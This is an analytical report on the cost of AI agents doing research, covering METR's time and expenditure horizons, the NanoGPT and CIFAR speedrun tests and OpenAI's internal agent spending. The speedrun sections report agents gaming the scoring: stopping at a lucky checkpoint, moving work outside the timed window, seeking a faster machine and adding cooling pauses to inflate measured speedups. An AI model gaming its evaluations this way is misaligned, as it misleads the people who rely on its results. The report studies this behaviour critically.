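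### Replies from Ord, METR and Epoch AI

Ord commented on a draft of the reanalysis, and had already debated the question in public. In February 2026, in the comments under Redwood Research's essay on larger tasks, Ryan Greenblatt objected that METR's curves show how agents perform when cut off early, rather than the best they could do on a small budget, and Ord accepted the point.

METR's scaffold tells the agent how many tokens it has. An agent with millions of tokens may explore first and assemble its answer late, so cutting it off early can make it look incapable of work it could have done if told it had a smaller budget. METR said in July 2026 that one run cut short at several points is comparable to separate runs at several budgets only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on what it expects to happen next.

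This problem is visible in the chart, where some curves stay flat and then jump at the very end. They jump because the scaffold reminds the agent to submit its work when its tokens are nearly gone. Until the agent submits, METR's calculation counts the run as a failure, even if the agent has already solved the task. The hourly cost at the end of the curve may therefore include tokens the agent didn't need.

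Ord also noted in the same exchange that the curves are very steep at small budgets, with the horizon growing as roughly the fifth power of spending for some models. Doubling the budget would then lengthen the horizon about 32-fold, so a budget that is slightly too small can lose most of its value. He pointed out that on METR's chart of token use, OpenAI's older reasoning model o1 does better than o3 and GPT-5 at small budgets, although METR's warning about comparing token counts applies here too.

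Ord had also noticed that hourly costs can rise even when a new model beats the old one at every budget, and was unsure what to make of it. In an invented example, an old model reaches its saturation point at $1, where it handles one-hour tasks and more money barely helps. A new model handles two-hour tasks for $1 and ten-hour tasks for $100, where it saturates. Its hourly cost at saturation is $10, compared with $1 for the old model, yet a customer is better off with it at any budget. A higher hourly cost at saturation may simply mean that the new model can make use of more money. The hourly cost at the sweet spot is a better warning sign, because it can't rise if the new model does better at every budget.

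Before the dispute, METR itself thought agents were cheap but might not stay so. It was allowing recent models around 8 million tokens per task in September 2025, when METR researcher David Rein recorded episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026). Rein said that on longer tasks this was at least ten times cheaper than paying a suitable expert, but he expected very long tasks to become expensive as models got better at using extra computation.

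That allowance provides another check on Ord's figures. At GPT-5's list prices, 8 million tokens would cost $80 even if all were output, and $10 if all were input. Ord's rate of $120 an hour implies $240 for a two-hour task. Unless METR gave GPT-5 a much larger budget than usual, the estimated prices on the chart were at least three times too high.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that a new ability can be expensive at first but disputes that it stays expensive. Ord's data include only models that were the best available at release, so they leave out cheaper models that later match that performance. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27 percent on FrontierMath, while in December GPT-5.2 needed 5 million. Because GPT-5.2 costs more per token, the cost fell by a factor of about three in those eight months, or roughly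 five per year.

Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, even Ord's highest figure, $350 an hour for o3, would fall to the engineer's $120 in about six to eight months. Epoch AI cautions that the decline could slow, because there may be a size below which a model cannot be a good general agent. Small models trained to imitate large ones also seem more brittle.

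### From software tasks to research

The cost ratio near a two-hour horizon comes mainly from ordinary software, security and data work. Only six of the roughly 170 tasks in METR's original test suite come from RE-Bench, its set of machine-learning research tasks. In one of them, the agent has to restore the performance of a language model with scrambled word representations. Machine-learning engineers take about eight hours to do such tasks reasonably well.

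Automatic scoring also favours agents. Ord pointed out in an earlier paper, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, works best on tasks that a program can score. In follow-up work, METR found that agents performed substantially worse when evaluators judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it with an algorithm.

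METR rated its tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear feedback or limited resources, to try to measure how they differ from real work. Its longer tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length alone would predict. Extrapolating from these tasks to research papers is unreliable, but the pattern suggests that an agent would fail far more often at a two-hour piece of research than at a two-hour programming task, which would raise the cost per success accordingly. Agents improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones, though, so the measured rate of improvement may apply to research better than the measured success rates do.

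A result can pass an automatic test and still be unusable. In March 2026, METR reported that when recent agents' code changes passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, the maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of them. Suppose the same share applied to a two-hour task on which an agent spends 3 percent of the human cost per attempt and passes the test half the time. A usable result would take four attempts on average, or 12 percent of the human cost. A person would also have to check the two attempts that passed, which at half an hour each would take half as long as doing the task. Without an automatic test, the person would have to check all four attempts, which would take two hours and cancel the saving.

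METR's contractors took much longer to fix problems in METR's own software than its maintainers did, so the human cost in the comparison may be too high. If a researcher who knows a project needs a fifth of the time that an outsider does, an agent that costs 3 percent as much as the outsider costs 15 percent as much as the researcher.

Both analyses count only tokens. METR argues that a proper comparison should include every cost, such as running experiments. An engineer testing the same ideas would also need GPUs, and adding the same GPU cost to both sides narrows the gap in percentage terms but leaves the dollar saving unchanged. For example, if a person would earn $240 for a task, an agent would use $7 of tokens, and either would need $200 of experiments, the agent's total is 47 percent of the person's, compared with 3 percent when experiments are left out. If the agent runs twice as many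 experiments to reach the same result, its total rises to $407, only $33 less than the person's.

Comparing costs by the hour also treats a long project as a series of short ones. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people or agents could solve them separately. In a long research project, each result determines what to try next. A laboratory might be willing to pay more per hour for a week of coherent work by an agent than for forty unrelated one-hour jobs.

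The data also don't cover the newest models or the longest projects. The most recent model on METR's list is an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026. METR trusts its measurements only up to 16 hours, far less than the six-day shadow evaluations or the weeks of work that go into a typical paper.

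## People and agents spending toward the same result

Agents tend to be better value for the first small improvements to a training method, and people for later ones. Tests that give both the same problem and starting point show roughly how much spending it takes before people become better value. In the most detailed test, it took about $3,300. Hourly cost comparisons can't show this because they price separate tasks and don't measure how much improvement the next dollar would buy from agents or from people.

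### RE-Bench and PaperBench

METR's RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning tasks, showed the same pattern in 2024. METR compared 71 eight-hour attempts by human experts with attempts by agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

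An average eight-hour agent run used about $123 of tokens, while METR paid an expert about $1,855 for an attempt of the same length. Comparing people and agents over equal hours therefore favors people, because they cost more per hour. One expert attempt costs as much as about 15 agent runs, excluding the GPUs that both needed. But 15 runs are worth much more than one only if they find different things.

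OpenAI's PaperBench (2025) tests how well agents can reproduce the results of published machine-learning papers from scratch. An agent using o1 started faster than people with doctoral training in the field, but they overtook it after about 24 hours. On a set of three papers, the best human attempts earned 41 percent of the marks after 48 hours, compared with 27 percent for o1. A 12-hour run by the agent cost about $400 in tokens per paper, and automatic grading cost another $66. At an illustrative $100 an hour, 48 hours of human work would cost $4,800.

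Both tests use problems that researchers had already solved or that had many easy improvements left to find. An agent can do well on those and still fail to improve an algorithm that experts have been refining for years.

### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026 METR proposed a measure of where the balance tips. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and human researchers achieve the same improvement, so below that budget the agent is the better buy. Finding it takes two curves, one for how far an agent has improved the result at each level of spending and one for people. If human progress costs a steady c dollars per 1 percent, the horizon is the budget x at which

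agent's gain at x = x / c

Unlike a time horizon, the expenditure horizon counts partial progress and measures tokens, experiments and wages in the same unit. It exists only if the agent's progress slows sooner than people's. If the agent stayed ahead at every budget, there would be no horizon and no financial reason to pay people to work on that problem without the agent.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The training runs are tiny next to commercial ones, but some of the contest's methods have spread. Developers have trained models with a trillion weights using Muon, a rule for updating a model's weights that contributors invented during the speedrun.

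### What people spend on 1 percent

Nobody had tracked the human effort, so METR reconstructed it from two of the most prolific contributors' estimates of their hours on six records. Each record took between five and 40 hours. Together, the six took 142 hours and made training 9.8 percent faster, or 14 to 15 hours per 1 percent. Most of the time went on ideas that failed. One record took about 20 hours of searching for an idea and only three to five hours of tuning.

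For the other records, METR had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours from the code changes and discussions. Its estimates came to about 10 hours per 1 percent. But on the six records where METR could compare, the model's total was 37 percent below the contributors' own estimates, probably because failed experiments don't appear in the code. Scaling the model's estimates up to match gives about 16 hours per 1 percent. METR assumes a junior AI researcher costs $150 an hour, so each 1 percent costs about $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

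On the same basis, the whole contest had taken about 1,650 hours, or roughly $250,000 of labour. The early records cost around $200 per 1 percent improvement, because contributors mostly used techniques that other researchers had already developed. Since January 2025, the cost has stayed near $2,500. This is surprising, since easy ideas should run out, and METR doubts the cost would stay steady over much more progress.

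The estimate is uncertain because its correction for the model's underestimates is based on only six records. The correction's 95 percent interval runs from 1.07 to 2.62, which puts the cost of 10 hours at $150 an hour between $1,600 and $3,900 per 1 percent. That range doesn't account for the possibility that contributors misremembered their hours.

### What $10,000 bought from agents

METR gave six models the code behind record 78, which was set in March 2026 with a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 on tokens and GPU rental combined over five days. It had continuous access to 32 H100s and could test changes as often as it liked. If an agent stopped early, the scaffold prompted it to continue.

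Training times vary by chance, so METR reran every promising solution at least 40 times. The apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in the reruns, so their expenditure horizon is zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 cut training time by about 1.5 percent, or 1.3 seconds, and GPT-5.5 cut it by about 1 percent. At $2,500 per 1 percent, people would have cut it by 4 percent for $10,000.

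Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. At that share, the tokens for a $10,000 run cost only $1,000 to $3,000, so cheaper tokens would do little to lower the total.

METR had first tried starting from a much older record, a five-minute version from November 2024, but discarded the results because the agents already knew some of the later records. One agent running Claude Opus 4.7 said it would apply "known speedrun improvements". None of the models showed knowledge of records after number 78. Developers may still have trained their models on the contest itself, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether it does so.

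### Finding the crossing point

METR's main estimate of Claude Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon is $3,300. People would gain 1 percent for each $2,500 spent, so $3,300 would gain them 3,300 / 2,500 = 1.32 percent, and the agent must also have gained 1.32 percent by then. The agent was ahead until that point, then quickly fell behind because it found almost nothing more, while people would have kept gaining at the same rate.

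METR repeated the calculation assuming a lower and a higher human cost. The gains in this table come from dividing each horizon by the assumed cost.

| Human cost per 1% | Opus 4.8 horizon | Opus 4.8 gain at that budget | GPT-5.5 horizon | GPT-5.5 gain at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

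A tenfold change in the assumed human cost moves Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold. If people are cheap, they overtake the agent almost at once, while it is still making its first small gains. If they are expensive, they overtake it long after it has stopped improving, and the horizon is roughly the agent's ceiling multiplied by the human cost. The $14,400 figure is above the $10,000 limit on a run, so it depends on the agent's curve staying nearly flat beyond what METR measured.

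A buyer can narrow this wide range by considering what it pays its researchers. At 16 hours per 1 percent, $1,000 corresponds to a wage of about $63 an hour and $10,000 to $625. The rows nearer the bottom of the table fit a laboratory that pays its researchers several hundred dollars an hour, and those nearer the top fit a university that employs graduate students. The ranking of the two models depends less on the wage, although GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead in the top row.

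The table also shows that returns fell quickly. GPT-5.5 gained 0.92 percent from the first $2,300 spent and only 0.02 percent more from the next $7,100. Stopping the run at $2,300 would have kept nearly all of the gain for about a quarter of the cost.

Even $2,300 is too late to stop, because at the horizon the customer has saved nothing. The agent has by then cost exactly what people would have charged for the same gain. The saving at any budget x is

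saving = c × agent's gain at x − x

What METR calls the cost saving is largest where the next dollar buys as much from people as from the agent. METR thinks this saving reflects an agent's economic value better than the horizon does, though it is harder to estimate.

METR's scaffold was probably wasteful, since the agents always had 32 GPUs available and ran many experiments of doubtful value. If a better scaffold delivered the full 1.5 percent gain for $1,000, the customer would save $2,750, because people would charge $3,750 for the same gain. But the horizon would rise only from $3,300 to $3,750. Cheaper runs can make agents much more profitable to use without letting them replace more of the human work.

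### Why a second run adds less

Even if $1,000 spent on an agent buys more than $1,000 of human work, running the agent again and again doesn't remove the need for people. METR explains this with an apple-picking model, in which the possible improvements to an algorithm are like apples on a tree. Agents pick the low apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the rest, while people pick more slowly but can reach any height. A second agent of the same kind can reach only the branches that the first has already stripped.

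Suppose an algorithm has 100 possible improvements left, each worth 0.1 percent, and an agent can find only 12 of them. Its first run costs $2,000 and finds 10, a gain of 1 percent that would have cost $2,500 in human labour. A second $2,000 run can find at most the remaining two, which people would have found for $500. Once the agent has found all 12, spending more on runs produces no further improvement.

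The model implies that a research group should run an agent first, then switch to paying people once the easy improvements are gone. When a stronger AI model comes out, it can find harder improvements, so the group should run agents again for a while. Agents would then lower the cost of research through a series of one-off savings, and after each one, further improvements would again cost as much as paying people to find them.

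It also implies that an agent's horizon depends on who worked on the problem before. Earlier work by people shortens the horizon only a little, because people find improvements both within and beyond an agent's reach, but earlier agents take exactly the improvements that the next agent could have found. Record 78 already included some improvements that AI systems had found, so METR's horizons may be shorter than they would be on code that only people had optimised. The researcher Andrej Karpathy got a larger gain in March 2026 from code that agents had probably not worked on before. In two days, an agent tried about 700 changes to his small training program, and about 20 of them together cut the time to reach a fixed standard by about 11 percent.

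Independent evidence suggests that agents' ideas overlap. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong project, agents without assigned directions converged on similar methods. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports that nearly all of 18 models from different developers found the same winning ideas on another version of the speedrun. Buying runs from several developers may therefore add less variety than a customer hopes.

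One improvement can make another possible, which the metaphor of low-hanging fruit leaves out. After other parts of the method had changed, Claude Opus 5 retuned a setting that had stopped yielding gains and set a new best result. If discoveries by people also open up new work for agents, they partly replenish the supply of easy improvements, and the switch from agents to people need not be so sharp.

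METR made a rough guess in March 2026 that agents could advance a well-studied problem by about as much as a month of professional work. The speedrun result was much smaller, since Opus 4.8's horizon of $3,300 pays for 22 hours of labour at $150 an hour, or about three working days.

### Costs and gains outside the estimate

METR counts the agents' GPU rental but not the GPUs that people used. Including those would raise the human cost by less than 10 percent, judging by the two contributors METR interviewed. They each spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing, for a combined total of 25 records. That is $240 to $320 per record, compared with $3,600 for the 24 hours of work that the average record took. The two contributors often experimented on a single GPU to save money, and one said that the bottleneck was ideas.

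Unrecorded thinking could matter far more. One of the two had also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking about ideas and discussing them with other contributors. Spread over that person's 18 records, this adds 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours of direct work. If the same were true of everyone, the human cost would be a little over $5,000 per 1 percent. At $5,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would be between $6,600 and $7,200, based on the points in the table. METR also leaves out the work of outside researchers whose papers inspired some of the records, though agents benefit from published research too.

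An adjustment for the quality of the agents' work goes in the other direction. The speedrun's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, reviewed the main ones by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and would have accepted roughly 70 percent of them. Those acceptable changes produced about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's. Counting only them, the gains were 0.9 and 0.5 percent, for which people would charge $2,250 and $1,250 respectively.

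The maintainer rejected changes that exploited the end of the run. One stopped training at the first check that happened to reach the target, and another froze part of the network just before the end. The maintainer described most of the rest as "mostly fiddling with knobs", adjustments to numerical settings that would be of little use for other models. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the code, largely by varying the same few settings. But by timing each step of training, it also found a faster way to feed data to the GPUs, which the maintainer thought was the best idea of the batch.

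With only the acceptable gains and the higher human cost of $5,000, Opus 4.8's horizon could be at most $4,500. The two corrections shift the estimate in opposite directions, and it remains a few thousand dollars after both. Either way, it is much smaller than the roughly $250,000 of labour already in the contest. It is far less certain whether the horizon would be similar on other research problems, especially those where progress comes in rare breakthroughs and neither curve is smooth.

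### Newer models on the speedrun

METR's published horizons stop at Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Prime Intellect, a company that rents out computing power and trains AI models, has tested newer models on the speedrun's optimizer track. Contestants on that track try to reach the target in as few training steps as possible, and they may change only the rule that updates the weights and a few related settings.

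Prime Intellect began with a two-week search in spring 2026. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 ran about 10,000 training experiments. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps, beating a human record of 2,990. The search used around 14,000 GPU-hours on H200s, which are more powerful than H100s, and 23.9 billion tokens. At an illustrative $2 per GPU-hour, the experiments would cost $28,000. The tokens would add about $12,000 even if they were all cached input at 50 cents per million. Prime Intellect used idle machines, so its real cost was probably lower.

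The agents also relied on human work that this bill does not include. They could read the proposals that other contestants were posting, and their winning methods drew heavily on those proposals. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. Its staff also intervened about 100 times, mostly to see what the agents were doing but sometimes to enforce the rules or restart the agents.

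In August, Prime Intellect ran a stricter test, with 153 runs and no internet access. The agents started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, and the best human claim was 2,600. Each run had eight H200s. The next table uses results from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, and its GPU costs assume all eight were in use throughout at $2 an hour.

| Model | Best result (steps) | Share of gap to human record closed | Days | Tokens | Approximate GPU cost |
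|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 | 800 million | $3,300 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 | 183 million | $1,100 |
| Kimi K3, best scaffold | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 | 112 million | $1,400 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 | 318 million | $1,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 | 2.9 billion | $2,300 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 | 70 million | $400 |

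Experiments account for most of these costs too. If nearly all of Opus 5's input came from the cache, its tokens cost about $110 at list prices, a tenth of the GPU cost. GPT-5.6 Sol used 16 times as many tokens as Opus 5 but closed a smaller share of the gap.

The cost of reaching a given result seems to be falling on this problem. Fable 5 reached 3,010 steps in its first day, slightly better than Opus 4.8 did in three days, so it needed about a third of the GPU time. Opus 5 matched the spring search's 2,930 steps with about 560 GPU-hours instead of 14,000. That 25-fold difference is partly an artefact, because the spring total covers two agents and a session that produced nothing, and the newer model may have been trained on the published methods. Prime Intellect also started most models at least three times and continued only the best attempt after a day. Including two abandoned 24-hour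 attempts, Opus 5 used about 940 GPU-hours, roughly a fifteenth of the spring total.

Small differences in the table mean little, because two runs by the same model typically ended their first day 54 steps apart, or 8 percent of the gap. According to Prime Intellect, the better models stood out by how they ran experiments. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad result, or after a crash they had caused. Stronger ones repeated borderline tests, ran the full set of eight only when the odds justified it, and later removed changes that had stopped helping. This judgement saves GPU time, which accounts for most of the cost.

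Fable 5 also kept making progress for longer than the agents in METR's test, though its returns fell steeply. It closed 41 percent of the gap on the first day and another 41 percent over the following week or so. Its progress may have lasted longer partly because the August baseline left many known improvements to find, whereas record 78 came after two years of competition. None of the August runs produced a fundamentally new method.

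These results can't be turned into expenditure horizons, since nobody has estimated what human progress costs on the optimizer track. *NanoGPT-Bench*, a related test by the company Intology, does measure agents against five months of human work. According to Prime Intellect, agents given eight H100s for about 2.7 days recovered less than 10 percent of the human progress. The GPU time would cost roughly $1,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

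### The CIFAR speedrun

Claude Fable 5 has also beaten a record that older models could not. The CIFAR speedrun is a contest to train an image classifier to 94 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, as fast as possible on one A100 GPU. The best known solution took 1.98 seconds. In a 2026 test, Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each made five attempts, with 100 million tokens per attempt and no internet access. Fable 5 cut the time to 1.83 seconds, a 7.6 percent reduction. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made no progress from the same starting point.

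Most of Fable 5's gain came from training on shrunken images first and moving to full size later, so the early steps take less computation. The technique is common in other image contests, but none of the public solutions to this one had used it. Fable 5 found it in four of its five attempts. Opus 4.8 listed the same idea but dropped it, writing incorrectly that the existing solution already worked that way.

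An attempt was cheap. At Fable 5.1's prices, and with the mix of tokens in the earlier 100-step example, 100 million tokens cost about $93, before GPU rental. Checking the result was harder, because the scoring program showed a 22 percent improvement for Fable 5, nearly three times the real one. The agent had moved some of the work before the start of the timed period, and it had resubmitted code to try to get a faster machine. The testers had to work out which changes were legitimate and run the solutions 200 times.

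Extra budget made the problem worse. In its best attempt, the agent declared the work complete with half its tokens left, but the scaffold prompted it to continue. It then added a 60-second pause before each timed run so that the GPU could cool down, which cut the measured time by about 9 milliseconds without improving the solution itself. A plot of raw scores against spending would show steady gains when there were hardly any.

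### METR's November results and people working with agents

METR now uses a constrained version of the contest, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, when it evaluates models before release. METR (2026) included it among five tasks for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", mainly because of its performance on this speedrun. Anthropic could review and edit both of METR's summaries, and neither gives an expenditure horizon. Still, the November finding is in the same direction as Prime Intellect's results, where each stronger model got further before its progress slowed.

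Progress on speedruns may not carry over to research without a score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's broader update that month, evaluated public models on work relevant to AI research. Some of the new tasks depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. On such a task, the agent's gain is zero at every budget METR tried, and its expenditure horizon is also zero, however cheap tokens become. The rejected papers in the shadow evaluations also suggest that speedrun progress may not carry over to such research.

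All of these comparisons are between agents working alone and people working alone, but most researchers now work with agents. A person with an agent could do better than either alone, by supplying ideas that the agent can't reach and leaving the tuning to it. But METR found in 2025 that people can do worse with AI help than without it. Plotting the curve for people working with agents would take an experiment in which some people have agents and others don't, at several budgets. METR considers this difficult to organise.

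A pilot from late November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), comes closer. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. At $150 an hour, that saved about $540 of human time per person, so the newer model would be worth using if it added less than that to the cost of tokens and experiments. Because everyone had an agent, the pilot doesn't show how much either group would have achieved without one.

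## What laboratories and universities spend on agents

OpenAI's median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, at the prices an outside customer would pay. That was four times as much as in mid-August and twice what METR assumes a junior AI researcher costs. Universities have much less to spend, although at least one academic's AI bill has passed $100,000. Unlike controlled tests, records of real use show how much agent work people choose to buy, but they are weaker evidence of what the work was worth.

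### OpenAI's own use

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of the year. By mid-August, median usage had passed $600 a day at API prices, and the 90th percentile had passed $7,000. The figures cover everyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

Before June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than the staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays, or about 25 hours, for every workday of human labour.

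OpenAI updated these numbers in November in a second report, *Research acceleration* (2026). The median reached $2,400 a day in October, up 62 percent from September, and the 90th percentile reached $23,000, up 105 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents ran for an average of 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026).

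The 90th percentile was $23,000 a day, so one researcher in ten used more than that, although Udinmwen (2026), in a TechRadar article on the update, describes researchers using "up to $23,000 a day". The average was at least $3,260, well above the median, because a tenth of researchers used at least $23,000 and another four tenths used at least $2,400.

Spending has recently doubled about once a month, according to Edelman and Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (2026). They estimated a separate growth rate for each stretch between breakpoints, so the latest rate rests on a short period. Data from after they published in early October agree with their estimate, since spending rose from $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, or two doublings in about two months. The median researcher's output tokens had earlier grown almost as fast, rising 56-fold between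 November 2025 and June 2026, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). That is a doubling about every five weeks.

Spending can't grow at this rate for long. Twelve more monthly doublings would raise the median researcher's spending to nearly $10 million a day, and computing capacity would run short well before then.

### Yearly sums and researchers' pay

The next table converts the daily figures into yearly rates, assuming the same usage on each of 230 working days. It compares them with the cost of a junior researcher, which METR assumes is $150 an hour. That comes to $276,000 for a year of eight-hour days.

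| | Per day | Per year | Multiple of the researcher's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, mid-August | $600 | $138,000 | 0.5 |
| Median, October | $2,400 | $552,000 | 2 |
| 90th percentile, mid-August | $7,000 | $1.6 million | 6 |
| 90th percentile, October | $23,000 | $5.3 million | 19 |

Usage was much lower earlier in 2026, so the typical researcher's actual total for the year will be far below $552,000. Many of OpenAI's researchers probably also cost more than $276,000 a year. For someone who costs $1 million a year, a full year of usage at the October median would add 55 percent.

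A survey in the November report gives a rough idea of how much the staff value their agents. The median respondent would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount, or 30 percent of its computing power, to keep them. If each researcher costs $1,200 a day, a team of ten that gives up four people saves $4,800 a day, or $800 for each of the six who remain. The agents' list price is $2,400 a day per researcher. The savings would cover that only if each researcher cost at least $3,600 a day, or about $830,000 a year, which is possible at a leading laboratory. However, the question was hypothetical, only 101 people answered, and a good researcher may be worth much more to a team than their pay.

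### What the dollar figures include

OpenAI doesn't pay API prices for its own models. If its cost were a third of the list price (a hypothetical figure), the October median would be $800 a day, two thirds of the cost of METR's junior researcher.

When chips are scarce, though, internal use still takes GPUs away from other work. In August, new security rules restricted work on GPT-6 Astra, and over the following week the number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class models in one set of training workloads fell by 59 percent. OpenAI reports that other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity, so researchers evidently had other work waiting for those GPUs.

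The dollar figures also cover only tokens. In METR's speedrun test, experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. At those proportions, $2,400 of tokens would mean another $5,600 to $21,600 for experiments. Experiments are probably a smaller share of the cost at OpenAI, because its researchers use agents for a lot of coding and troubleshooting that needs few experiments. Still, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. OpenAI's supply of computing power had also grown, so agents may not be the only cause.

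### Running time and results

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that agents produce more than three days of research output for every day that people work. However, OpenAI measured the agents' running time rather than their output, so eight hours spent on a dead end count as a full workday.

Success rates are a better guide to results. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents completed the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. These are the shares that agents completed without human intervention, as EconoTimes reports them:

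| Length of task for a person | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If the cost per attempt had stayed the same, the cost of an unaided success would have fallen by half for the shorter tasks and by 63 percent for the longer ones. But researchers may also have learned which tasks to delegate, so the models themselves may have improved less than the table suggests.

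The success rate varied even more by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. A laboratory could therefore get good value from agents in one part of its work and poor value in another, and a median across all researchers would not show the difference.

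In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. The cost of a result therefore includes the time a person spends choosing the task, correcting the agent and checking its work. OpenAI hasn't published an estimate of that time.

Researchers who spoke to OpenAI for the November report complained about agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". According to The Rundown AI, they said people had come up with the ideas sampled from GPT-6 Astra's development, but that Codex had helped generate key insights for training the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Agents may therefore have begun to contribute ideas as well as labour, though this is OpenAI's account of its own product.

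Anthropic has released measures of how much agents contribute to its work, but not of what they cost. It estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

METR's outside assessment of Anthropic comes closer to measuring output. METR found that the company's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The assessment wasn't a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, that gain is small compared with the 56-fold rise in OpenAI's median token use.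 Although the figures come from different companies, the gap is a reason not to treat growth in usage as growth in research.

### Customers who pay the bill

Researchers outside the AI laboratories have to find the money to pay for AI. James Zou, who runs a research group at Stanford University, has spent "well over US$100,000" on it, according to Nature's *AI bills can be as big as a postdoc salary*. That is more than an illustrative $80,000 for a postdoctoral researcher's salary and benefits. It would cover about 42 days of spending by OpenAI's median researcher at the October rate.

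Many academics spend much less. *Cost and Budget*, a guide to AI tools for researchers, lists the cheapest useful subscription in early 2026 at $20 a month. A full set of tools, with dictation, meeting transcription, a coding agent and a second AI for web search, costs about $140 a month, or $1,700 a year. Zou's bill would pay for nearly 60 such sets for a year. These prices are a poor measure of how much computing subscribers use, because a subscription can cost a small fraction of what the same usage would cost at API prices, as it did for the mathematicians in *Beyond the Library*.

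Some universities share computing centres that run models for them, so researchers may never see a bill. CERIT-SC, a Czech academic computing centre, processed about 31.3 million AI requests between January and mid-July 2026, or 160,000 a day, according to e-INFRA CZ. It can track its daily operating costs fairly precisely. Similar records from other centres would be valuable, because there seems to be no broad survey of what universities spend on agents or how much funders allow for them. Zou's group is probably far from typical, and a few cases aren't enough to tell whether academic spending is doubling every month or every year.

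Some companies have also found their bills hard to control. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in the first four months of the year, according to The Online Citizen's *AI compute costs now surpass human salaries, senior tech executives warn* (2026). Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, said that his team's computing cost more than its employees. That computing may include training and experiments as well as agents, so its cost isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's figures.

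### Why spending rises while prices fall

The simplest explanation is that people buy more of something when it gets cheaper. Total spending rises if the amount they buy grows faster than the price falls. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a fixed level of ability falls 13-fold a year, which is about 19 percent a month. At that rate, people have to buy about 2.5 times as much work for spending to double in a month.

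Lower prices are unlikely to explain all of that, because each 1 percent cut in price would have to raise usage by about 4 percent, which is a very strong response. OpenAI's researchers also presumably don't pay for their tokens, so price affects them only through the limits the company sets.

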